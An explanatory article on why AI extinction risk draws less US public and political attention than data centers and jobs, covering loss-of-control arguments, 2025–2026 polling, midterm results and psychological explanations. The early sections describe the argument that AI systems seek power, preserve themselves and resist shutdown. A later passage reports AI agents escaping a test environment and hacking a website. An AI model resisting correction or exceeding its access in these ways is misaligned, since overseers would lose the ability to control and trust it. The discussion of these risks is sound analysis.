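# Why AI extinction risk gets less public and political attention than data centers and jobs

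## What does it mean to say that attention to AI extinction risk lags?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Early in the history of computing, Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised the possibility that machines might escape human control (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Since 2023, many AI researchers and the heads of several leading AI companies have publicly said they take the danger seriously. Yet in 2025 and 2026, most political attention to AI in the United States went to the data centers that house AI systems, electricity bills, jobs and children. People who say that attention to extinction risk lags are referring to this contrast. How wide the gap looks depends on what counts as attention.

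### The argument that AI could end humanity

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) briefly sets out the best-known argument, which has four steps. Some AI systems will become capable enough to endanger humanity. Some of those systems will have goals that conflict with human goals. Some of the systems with conflicting goals will seek power to achieve them. Humans will then lose their power to these systems, which would be an existential catastrophe even if some people survived.

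An AI system can have goals that conflict with those of the people who built it because developers do not write goals into a modern system line by line. They train it, adjusting it until its behavior scores well, and what it learns may differ from what they wanted. In a small example from the *International AI Safety Report*, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old location. Researchers call a system misaligned when its behavior conflicts in this way with what its developers, its users or society intended.

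*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes the argument that AI systems could seek power. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and a system that has been switched off can't reach any goal. So a system that pursues a goal effectively will tend to gather resources, preserve itself and resist interference, whatever the goal is. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith contrasts this with an ordinary malfunction, which may cause severe damage but does not resist efforts to repair it. A power-seeking system would work against the people who wanted to stop it, possibly with more skill than they had.

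Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems that act against human interests. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, it would require AI systems that are able to undermine human control, tend to use that ability harmfully, and operate in a setting that gives them the access to do so. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. As of February 2026, according to the report, AI systems showed early signs of the relevant abilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control.

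Humans could also lose control without any machine seizing it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, counts passively ceding control as loss of control. *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), gives the fullest account of how that might happen. It starts from the observation that economies and governments serve people tolerably well partly because they cannot run without people. Pay for human work has made up about 60% of US economic output for over a century, and wages give people money to spend and states something to tax. If AI does the work more cheaply, companies that keep humans in charge lose to companies that do not, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has little reason to represent its citizens. Each change makes the next harder to resist, because those who gain from it can spend their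 gains on influencing politics and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues argue that, even if no single system rebels, people could end up permanently unable to influence their future, and perhaps unable even to feed themselves.

### Tangible concerns and data centers

Tangible AI concerns are harms that people can see or expect in their own lives without following a multi-step argument, such as a nearby data center, a higher power bill, a lost job or a child attached to a chatbot. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* describes Americans as worried that AI will take jobs, raise electricity rates, enrich the wealthy and hurt the environment.

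A data center is a site that houses computers for storing, processing and transmitting information. Data centers existed long before chatbots, and ordinary internet services run on them. The ones that companies now build for AI differ mainly in using much more electricity for their size. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a standard cabinet of AI chips, a little over two meters tall, that draws more than 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 American homes. A cabinet in an ordinary data center commonly draws a tenth of that. Almost all this power turns into heat, which air alone cannot carry away fast enough, so operators pump liquid past the chips and in many cases evaporate water outside to release the heat.

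Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, one of the largest, will need as much electricity as the population of Seattle, occupy a plot larger than 450 soccer fields, and cost $32 billion to build and equip. The fiber-optic cable inside could circle the Earth 16 times, according to OpenAI (Fortune, 2026).

AI companies need so many data centers because it takes computing power both to train a model, by running an immense number of calculations over its training data, and to run the finished model each time somebody asks it a question. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, would have taken about 400,000 years on a single tablet computer. The computing power used to train the leading models has grown about fivefold a year, or 125-fold in three years. *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Goldman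 Sachs put US investment in AI at about $600 billion for 2026, roughly 2% of the economy.

Developers choose sites for data centers mostly by where they can get power. Distance from users hardly matters, because a model takes far longer to generate an answer than the network takes to deliver it. In the United States, the search for power has drawn the biggest projects to the South and the Midwest, often to places with no previous connection to the AI industry. People there can see the building site, read the utility's rate notice and find out when the planning board meets, whereas extinction risk has no site and no agreed date. The two subjects overlap in one respect, since companies use these data centers to train the systems that people worried about extinction fear most.

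### Four kinds of attention

Arguments about how much attention a risk gets often run together four different things.

Stated concern is the share of people who say they are worried when a survey names the risk for them. Respondents don't have to raise the subject themselves or do anything about it. The first evidence of opposition to data centers is also a survey answer. In a Gallup poll, seven in ten Americans said they opposed one in their area (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*).

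Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind and how much it weighs in a choice such as a vote. Pollsters try to measure it by asking people to rank issues, or to name the most important problem without prompting.

Political action by citizens includes protesting, speaking at hearings, giving money and voting on local measures. How much people act depends on their opportunities as well as how strongly they feel. For example, a town can hold a vote on a data center, but it can't decide whether an AI company trains a stronger model.

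The political agenda is the set of issues that officials are actively working on at a given time. Legislators and their staff have limited hours, so one issue often gets onto the agenda by pushing another off.

People can say they are very concerned about an issue without acting on it, as with money in politics. Americans across the political spectrum call it a very big problem, according to *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (Shepard, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey report. But a voter who sincerely gives that answer may still choose a candidate because of the price of groceries, never attend a meeting about campaign finance, and elect a representative who never works on a bill about it. *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran were voters' top priorities in Gallup polling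 shortly before the 2026 midterm elections.

In those elections, one Republican pollster found AI at the very bottom of the list of things that drove people's votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). Yet on the same day, the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local contests over data centers. So data centers mattered little in the national vote but prompted a great deal of local action. Anyone who compares attention to extinction risk with attention to data centers has to say which measure they are using, because both issues may have almost no effect on votes for Congress.

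A risk can appear in technical regulation while playing almost no part in campaigns. In the European Union, a code of practice calls on developers of general-purpose AI to assess four systemic risks, and losing control of a system is among them. A California law also addresses loss of control. In the 2026 governors' races, however, candidates argued about data centers. VandeHei and Allen reported that Tom Tiffany, the Republican nominee in Wisconsin, ran advertisements attacking an opponent for suggesting that the state could become an AI data hub for the world.

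Framing affects all four measures. To frame an issue is to present it so that some aspects stand out and suggest a cause and a remedy. Supporters can present a data center as a source of construction work and tax revenue, while opponents can present it as a rich company's claim on the local power supply. Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* that much of the debate in 2025 set humans against machines, a frame that had philosophical merit but moved few voters. They recommend setting ordinary people against economic elites instead.

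Academic research is of limited help. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public views about AI and found that researchers often use perception, attitude, opinion and acceptance interchangeably. Hardly any of the empirical studies covered artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans across all kinds of tasks. Most of what scholars know about public opinion on AI therefore concerns its use in areas such as hospitals, schools and self-driving cars.

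### Timeline

- March 2023: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organization concerned with risks from powerful technologies, publishes an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems.
- May 2023: The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.
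- November 2023: Britain hosts the first AI Safety Summit, which concentrates on misuse and loss of control.
- September 2024: California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoes SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest AI models.
- July 2025: The US Senate almost unanimously rejects a proposal to stop states from regulating AI.
- December 2025: President Donald Trump signs an executive order that directs his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them.
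- January to March 2026: Developers cancel a record number of data centers as local opposition, which had been growing since 2025, spreads through many states.
- April 2026: Port Washington, Wisconsin, becomes the first place in the country where voters adopt a measure to limit data centers, according to Pluribus News' *Data center opposition spurs local ballot measures*.
- August 2026: Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, who had earlier welcomed data centers, signs an order imposing strict requirements on their developers.
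- September 8, 2026: Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, posts a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. It reaches over 150 million views within two days, as Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, reported.
- November 3, 2026: Americans vote in the midterm elections. Local voters approve 27 measures that limit data centers or express opposition to them, including five full bans, by the count of Bonatesta (2026), in *Voters favored limiting data center development*.

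### Competing explanations

Several explanations could account for the gap, and more than one may be true. Extinction may be too hard to imagine, since nobody has lived through anything like it. Campaigners may have framed it badly, frightening voters who wanted someone to blame and a solution. It may not involve a local decision that ordinary people can influence, such as a zoning permit. People may pay more attention to nearer problems, such as other AI risks or the cost of living. Industry lobbying may also have reduced attention to it. Mills reported that Leading the Future, a political network that an OpenAI co-founder helps to fund, announced about $100 million in backing when it launched in August 2025.

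People may also have heard the warning and not believed it, perhaps because it comes from the companies that sell the technology, or because it lacks proof. Forlini complained that Coxon's post contained no documents, no specific incidents, and nothing a regulator could act on.

People who doubt the risk may distrust whoever is warning about it, but they may also find the evidence itself thin. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 experimental studies of behavior that could lead to loss of control, such as deception and self-preservation, and rated the case for the risk "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of the risk. Most of the studies pointed toward danger, but many relied on artificial test settings, and none gave strong grounds for expecting the same behavior in real use. The rating carries some weight because three of the six authors work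 with the Future of Life Institute, the organization behind the 2023 pause letter, and had no obvious reason to play the danger down. But the review covered only systems available up to mid-2025. By September 2026 the public had learned that OpenAI's AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked the website Hugging Face, so anyone still basing their doubts on the older experiments was judging systems that developers had already replaced.

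## How worried are people about AI extinction, and does it affect their votes?

In a September 2026 poll, nearly three-quarters of Americans said they were concerned about AI threatening human survival. In a post-election survey that November, 1% of voters named AI as the issue that drove their vote. These results are compatible because people can worry about a danger without basing their vote for Congress on it. Both results also depend on how pollsters word their questions, and other polls from the same weeks gave quite different results.

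### Concern about human survival

Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, reports responses to the question "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those polled, 38% said they were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Quinnipiac interviewed 1,202 adults from September 24 to 27, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026). The interviews took place about two weeks after Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone had spread across the internet.

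Quinnipiac also offered four options for what American AI companies should do. Of those who answered, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. A larger share, 86%, favored making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% were opposed.

When Quinnipiac asked Americans which worried them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Brian O'Neill, a Quinnipiac computer scientist, concluded that Americans are much more worried about misuse. That is a fair reading, but people who feared both had to choose one. The question also did not separate extinction from smaller harms. Someone who fears that terrorists will use AI to design a deadly virus is worried about misuse and possibly about extinction too.

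Other pollsters found similar unease in the same weeks. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on September 18, reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and that they wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Ortutay and Sanders' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) covered a poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Only about half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China.

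Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans. In a survey for The Economist from September 18 to 21, 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). But the question was about AI risks in general, which could include anything from fraud to catastrophe.

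A much lower figure for extinction appeared in October, in a poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling firm Ipsos. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) gives the share of respondents who saw a high risk of each of several possible consequences of AI. Hacking of secure computer systems came first, at 73%, followed by the loss of many jobs (65%), people losing the ability to make decisions without AI (62%) and growing economic inequality (54%). Human extinction came last of these, at 33%. The party split was similar to YouGov's, with 40% of Democrats, 34% of independents and 24% of Republicans seeing a high risk of extinction.

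Extinction's last place on that list does not show that people are neglecting it. AI systems had already hacked other companies' computers by then, so it makes sense that fewer people rated extinction a high risk. The 33% who did is still a large share for such a drastic outcome, and close to the 34% of Americans who saw a big chance that AI would make everyday tasks easier.

### How wording changes the answer

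Quinnipiac's 73% and Ipsos's 33% are 40 points apart, although the two polls took place within three weeks of each other. Most of the difference probably comes from the questions. Quinnipiac asked about concern over something that "could potentially" happen, with no date attached. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could reasonably tell Quinnipiac they were somewhat concerned and tell Ipsos the risk was not high. Without the people who were only somewhat concerned, Quinnipiac's figure falls to 38%, close to Ipsos's. About a third of Americans seem to regard extinction by AI as a serious prospect, and roughly another third seem uneasy about it.

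Responses to questions about AI in general depend heavily on which answers pollsters offer. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys that asked Americans for their overall view of AI. Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, which 37% chose, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. A survey by Gallup and Bentley University also offered a middle answer. Gallup (2026) reports that 52% said AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 9% said it does more good. Where pollsters offered no middle answer, many more people gave a positive one. In an earlier Quinnipiac poll, from March, 34% expected AI to do more good than harm in their daily lives, and 42% told Ipsos that AI was good for society.

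The share of Americans with a favorable view of AI ranged from 9% to 42%, depending largely on whether the survey let them avoid taking a side. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five surveys, and Roser treats this as the dependable finding. The polls on extinction can be read the same way. The exact percentage means little, but in every one of these polls, the share who take the danger seriously represents tens of millions of adults.

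A poll's reliability also depends on how pollsters recruit respondents. Roser included only surveys that contact people at random, and left out those that use panels anyone can join. In one open-panel poll he cites, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed. YouGov selects and weights its respondents to match the population, but they come from a panel of volunteers, so its party split is a little less trustworthy than the Ipsos one.

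### AI as a voting issue

Estimates of how much AI mattered in the 2026 midterm elections vary even more than estimates of concern. EconoTimes collected several polls from before the vote, and Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 196 Politics July Survey* (2026) provides another figure. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) covers the exit polls, which are surveys of people who have just voted. The libertarian magazine Reason compared the exit polls with an October NBC News poll. Mills described a post-election survey by Cygnal, a Republican polling firm.

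| What the pollster asked about | Subject | Share | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether it was a major factor in the vote | Data centers | More than half | CBS News |
| Whether it was among the most important issues in the vote | AI | 35% | EconoTimes |
| Whether it was extremely important to the vote for Congress | Data center construction | 30% | EconoTimes |
| The most important issue facing the country | AI data centers | 3% | Reason |
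| The one issue candidates should talk about, in the respondent's own words | Technology and AI | 2% | Pew Research Center |
| What drove the vote | AI | 1% | Mills |

The top three rows come from questions that let people call many issues important. The 35% for AI, for instance, is from an AP-NORC poll of 1,119 adults in October. In the same poll, 85% named the economy as one of the most important issues in their vote, 84% the cost of living, 69% health care and 64% the war with Iran. With AI, these shares add up to 337%, so the average respondent named more than three of the five. When people can give only one answer, the shares add up to at most 100%, and the cost of living takes up a large part of that.

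A voter might worry most about grocery prices, then about health insurance, and also dislike a data center proposed nearby. This voter could truthfully tell an exit pollster that data centers were a major factor and tell Cygnal that the economy mattered most to their vote. If most voters thought this way, data centers would be a major factor for a majority and the top issue for almost nobody, which is roughly what the polls found.

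Pew tested how a question's format affects the answers. In July 2026 it asked 3,554 people which one issue they would most like candidates for Congress to talk about. About half answered in their own words, and the rest chose from a list of five issues or wrote in another. Among people answering in their own words, 27% named the economy and 4% named health care, compared with 47% and 19% among people given the list. Another 27% of those answering in their own words named no issue.

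AI was not on Pew's list, so the 2% who named it, or technology more broadly, did so unprompted. The same share named crime and public safety, while 1% named education and 1% named the environment. As the result for education suggests, a low score on this kind of question shows that an issue is not the first thing people think of, but is weak evidence that they don't care about it.

Single-choice questions can also hide one issue inside another. Reason noted that voters' main complaint about data centers was that they could raise electricity prices, and that the cost of living was the most common top issue in the NBC poll. Some people who chose the cost of living may have been thinking of their power bills.

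Prompted ratings have the opposite weakness. Once a pollster names an issue, voters can easily agree that it was a major factor, whether or not it changed their vote. CBS News found that most voters who opposed having a data center in their community backed Democrats. But most Republicans also opposed one, and they still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. According to Reason, Democrats who featured data centers in their advertising tended to do worse than Democrats who did not. The magazine suggests this was because candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, so voters saw little difference between them on the issue.

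The same may be true of AI as a whole. In a July survey, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. Ortutay and Sanders found that few Americans thought either party had an advantage on AI, although 67% disapproved of how President Trump was handling it. A worry can decide a vote only if the voter believes that one candidate would do something about it and the other would not. Cygnal's respondents also showed concern about AI. When asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, they placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

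None of the figures in the table is about extinction, but they set an upper limit on the share of people who voted mainly on it, because those people would also count as voting mainly on AI. Cygnal's figure puts that limit at 1%. In Pew's survey, 2% of the people who answered in their own words is about 36 people, including everyone who wanted to hear about social media, data centers or any other technology.

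### What people say in their own words

Open-ended questions about AI itself show which dangers people think of first. Civiqs, an online polling firm, surveyed more than 10,000 Americans between April and August 2025 and found that two-thirds did not trust AI to be safe (*Public Perceptions of AI*, 2025). The main reasons they gave were that AI produces inaccurate information, that bad actors can misuse it, and that it is not controlled or regulated enough.

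Extinction is not among these main reasons. The complaint about too little control comes closest, but people who make it may be thinking of unregulated companies rather than AI that nobody can stop. The survey is also weak evidence about how often people would mention extinction now, because it ended a year before Coxon's warning and because a question about whether AI is safe probably leads many people to think of the chatbot they already use.

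Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilize the public on AI risk, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland in June 2025. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that, without prompting, respondents placed AI below war, unemployment, mental health and climate change in importance. It also reports that online searches for "AI extinction" had stayed extremely low since 2022, even after the 2023 statement on extinction by AI company leaders and the British summit later that year. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when news spread of suicides linked to chatbots.

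People's comments about AI suggest why extinction rarely comes up. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was the loss of jobs, including his own. He could picture self-driving trucks running up and down Interstate 35 day and night. At an event that Mills covered, Andrew Mamo, who advised campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said voters felt that "the world was spinning faster" and slipping out of their control, rather than anger about any one thing AI was doing. That feeling somewhat resembles the fear of losing control of AI, but a pollster would not record it as a worry about extinction.

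### Has concern about loss of control fallen?

One figure credited to the Seismic Foundation suggests that public concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years. If that were right, years of warnings would have coincided with a sharp fall in concern, and campaigners would have good reason to change their message.

Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work at Seismic, described the trend differently in November 2025. They wrote that concern about loss of control was "holding steady", with around 60% of people concerned in various polls. Their sources for this include Seismic's own report on its five-country survey. They add that other studies are mixed, and some show a decline in concern about AI harms.

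The sampling is a problem as well. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a single round of interviews in June 2025, which cannot measure a change over two years, so the 67% must come from an earlier survey. Unless that survey put the same question to the same kind of people in the same countries, the fall could be a product of the wording. Wording could account for a drop as large as 31 points, since Quinnipiac and Ipsos differed by 40 points in autumn 2026, when public opinion had little time to change.

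Surveys that repeat the same question show the trend better, although they ask about AI in general. In 2021, Pew found about two people more concerned than excited about AI for every one more excited than concerned. In 2026 it found more than five, though the earlier survey had described AI slightly differently. The share of adults under 30 who told Gallup that AI did more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. Opinion has moved less over shorter periods. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply* (2026) found that the share expecting AI to have a negative effect on the country over ten years stayed at about 39% between spring and summer 2026, while opposition to local data centers grew by 12 points.

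The September warnings did not obviously change general opinion either. In March, 55% of Quinnipiac's respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, and in late September 53% did. Worry about extinction may have risen anyway, since people can become more afraid of a future catastrophe without changing their minds about how AI affects their daily lives.

The 67% and 36% figures are poor evidence that concern about loss of control dipped between 2023 and 2025, and anyone who cites them should say which two questions are being compared. These surveys do not rule out a dip, which may have happened as the novelty of ChatGPT wore off.

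### Britain and other countries

In surveys outside the United States, people also express more worry about AI than a low ranking as a political issue would suggest. Public First, a British research firm, polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Britain, France, Germany, Japan and Poland. Zhang and Johnson reported in *AI becomes a top global concern* that just over a third put the development of AI among their top concerns for the next five years. That placed AI ahead of immigration, energy security and rivalry between major powers.

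This seems to conflict with Seismic's finding that people in five countries, four of them European, rank AI low. Opinion may have shifted between the surveys, but the questions also differed. Public First let people name several concerns and asked about the next five years, which makes people more likely to name AI because most expect it to become more powerful. Its result is close to the 35% of Americans who told AP-NORC that AI was among the most important issues in their vote.

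In Britain, King's College London's *One in five Britons think AI will create civil unrest, study finds* describes the first wave of a new survey on AI and work, which included a representative sample of 2,000 members of the public. Fear about AI's effect on jobs and society was widespread in every group surveyed, but people were somewhat less worried about their own jobs. People often tell surveys that the country is in more trouble than they are themselves. Ipsos found a similar gap in America, where 57% called AI bad for society and 49% called it bad for them personally.

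In most of the 30 or more countries covered by Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026 Chapter 9 Public Opinion* (2026), majorities believed that AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. People in Southeast Asia were the most optimistic and had the most trust in their governments to regulate AI, while North Americans and Europeans expected less from AI. But the share of people who said that AI products made them nervous had risen to 52%, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026). These international surveys mostly cover AI products, work and regulation, so they cannot show whether fear of extinction is as common abroad as Quinnipiac found it to be in the United States.

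### Which measures show a lag

Polling does not clearly show that people are less concerned about extinction than about data centers. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 73% were concerned about human survival, and 72% opposed an AI data center in their community. This comparison slightly overstates concern about extinction, because half of the 73% were only somewhat concerned, whereas opposing a data center is a definite position. But when asked how likely different harms were, twice as many Americans saw a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs as saw a high risk of human extinction.

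Whenever people had to pick one issue as their reason for choosing a member of Congress, AI as a whole ranked near the bottom, and data centers did little better. Data centers looked far more important in the exit polls, where more than half of voters called them a major factor. There is no equivalent figure for extinction, so we can't compare the two on that measure.

Congressional staff had similar expectations. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) surveyed senior staffers in spring 2026 and asked which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Inflation and the cost of living were on 93% of the staffers' lists, and AI and data centers together were on 6%. Staffers who expected so little voter interest in AI had no strong electoral reason to spend time on any part of it, including extinction risk.

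Extinction risk lags behind data centers most clearly in local politics, where November ballots included measures on data centers but none on extinction risk.

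## Why is extinction by AI hard to picture, and is neglecting it a mistake?

Most Americans say they are concerned about AI and human survival when pollsters ask, but few bring it up themselves. One reason may be that common mental shortcuts lead people to misjudge unprecedented catastrophes, as Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008), drawing on decades of psychology experiments. Psychologists have since repeated some of the experiments behind this kind of explanation, and not all the results have held up. People may instead have weighed the danger and found other problems more pressing.

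### Psychological distance

Psychological distance is how far away an event feels to a person in time, place, social connection or likelihood. Extinction would happen everywhere and to everyone a person knows, so it can only feel distant in time or likelihood. It used to feel very distant in time. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) cites two surveys from the 2000s in which a slight majority did not expect humanity to go extinct at all, and most of the others thought it would take at least 500 years.

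According to construal level theory, developed by the psychologists Yaacov Trope and Nira Liberman, people think about distant events in simple, general terms and about near ones in detail. A year before a friend's wedding, a guest thinks about love and celebration, but by the day before, it's what to wear and how to get there from the hotel. If the theory is right, people will tend to think of extinction as an abstract idea and of a planned data center as trucks, noise and a power bill.

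In 1998, Liberman and Trope found that distance in time made people's thinking more abstract by 0.92 standard deviations, a large effect. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues repeated the test with 11,775 people in 27 countries and regions in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (2026). Participants imagined everyday actions happening soon or later, nearby or far away, and chose between descriptions of why and how someone does each action. The effect of distance in time was 0.08 standard deviations. The effect of distance in place was 0.04, compared with 0.55 in the original study, and the effect of likelihood was 0.03. Social distance had the opposite effect to what the theory predicts, but this disappeared once the researchers allowed for how pleasant the answers sounded.

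Defenders of the theory replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* that many participants were inattentive or not native speakers of the language used, that some translations lost the intended meaning, and that some instructions were confusing. They also reported a new study in which distance in time did have an effect. The faults they describe could have hidden a modest effect. But for inattention alone to shrink the effect from 0.92 to 0.08, roughly nine in ten participants would have had to ignore the instructions.

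The dispute is about whether distance makes people think more abstractly. Even if it doesn't, people may care less about a danger they expect to come after they die.

### Remembered disasters and films

People often judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this shortcut the availability heuristic in 1973. They asked people whether R appears more often as the first or third letter of English words. R is more common as the third letter, but most people said the first, because words like "rope" are easier to recall than words like "park".

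Yudkowsky describes later studies that found similar errors about danger. In a 1978 study, people judged that accidents killed as many Americans as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. A follow-up study found that such errors closely matched how often two newspapers reported each cause of death. People on flood plains often refuse flood insurance even when it is heavily subsidized. The geographer Robert Kates suggested in 1962 that they could not imagine a flood worse than those they had experienced. Yudkowsky concludes that people may underestimate the chance of human extinction because it has never happened.

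Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that films such as *The Matrix*, *The Terminator* and *Ex Machina* have given the public familiar ways to imagine losing control of AI. But they argue that these films also distort the danger, because audiences come to associate it with killer robots and heroes rather than with policy. Films may therefore make a robot uprising easy to imagine without helping people imagine the slower loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

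The larger problem for the availability explanation is that people's estimates of extinction risk are not low. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports surveys from 2022 and 2024 that asked Americans how likely humanity was to go extinct within 100 years from any cause. The median answer was 5% both times, and in China it was 15%. Many people are bad at estimating probabilities, so 5% may mean little more than "unlikely but possible". Still, anyone who gives that answer can conceive of extinction and takes the possibility seriously. So a belief that extinction can't happen is probably not what keeps it off people's lists of priorities.

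### Large numbers and lost futures

Another bias is insensitivity to the number of victims. In 1993, William Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups how much they would pay to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average was $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. People seemed to respond to the image of a single dying bird, regardless of how many there were. In a 1995 study of contaminated drinking water, people would pay about four times as much to avoid a risk of death 600 times as high.

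If feelings work this way, the death of eight billion people may not seem much worse than the death of a few thousand. But *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk* points out that insensitivity to scale can lead people to overestimate a danger as well as underestimate it. So it can't explain on its own why people would neglect extinction in particular.

Schubert and colleagues studied how people judge extinction itself, using a question from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. More than four in five ranked them in that order, from best to worst. The researchers then asked this group whether the greater difference was between no catastrophe and 80% dying or between 80% and 100% dying. People who count deaths will choose the first, while those who think mainly about the generations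 that would never live will choose the second, because humanity can recover from losing 80% of people but not from extinction. Parfit chose the second and expected most people to disagree.

Only 23% of the British participants and 19% of the Americans thought the second difference was greater, a view the researchers describe as finding extinction "uniquely bad". Other participants answered altered versions of the question.

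| Version of the question | British | American |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
| People become unable to have children, but nobody is killed | 47% | 29% |
| With a reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

People were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad when the victims were zebras or when nobody died, although the American result for the version without deaths could have been due to chance. Schubert and colleagues conclude that sympathy for the victims normally draws attention away from the lost future. Reminding participants that humanity could have a long future and that extinction would end it roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, which suggests that many people had not thought about the future at all. But the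 reminder was leading, so some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted.

These results don't show that the majority reasoned badly. Four times as many people die in the loss of the first 80% of humanity as in the loss of the remaining 20%, so people who chose the first difference were paying attention to numbers. Philosophers have long disputed whether it is a loss if people never come to exist, but nobody needs to settle that to want to prevent extinction, which would kill everyone alive today. When Americans in the same research were asked how strongly they felt that extinction needs to be prevented, their average answer was 6.0 out of 7.

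Schubert and colleagues also put the original question to people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. Of the 28 who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. Much of the audience for warnings about extinction sees it instead as the largest of several terrible disasters, and this difference may help explain why the warnings can fail to move people.

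### Death and exponential growth

Trippenbach and colleagues add two further explanations, the first of which comes from terror management theory, developed by psychologists in the 1980s. According to the theory, reminders of death make people anxious, and they defend themselves by avoiding or rejecting the message and holding more tightly to what they already believe. A slogan such as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" would catch people's attention and then lead them to dismiss it.

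The evidence for this theory has also weakened. In *Many Labs 4* (2022), Klein and colleagues repeated one of its classic experiments in more than a dozen laboratories and could not reproduce the result. People also did not obviously avoid the subject in September 2026, when Coxon's warning went viral. View counts are a poor measure of whether anyone took the warning seriously, but people who could not bear to think about extinction would have had little reason to share it.

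The second explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth, in which a quantity multiplies by the same factor in each period. Wagenaar and Sagaria demonstrated this in 1975. Trippenbach and colleagues cite later studies that found the same error among highly educated people, including some who knew about the bias.

The computing power used to train leading AI models has been growing about fivefold a year. If it starts at 1 unit, it reaches 5 after a year. Someone who expects it to keep rising by 4 units a year will predict 13 units after three years and 21 after five. If fivefold growth continues, the actual figures will be 125 and 3,125, so the prediction will be nearly ten times too low after three years and about 150 times too low after five.

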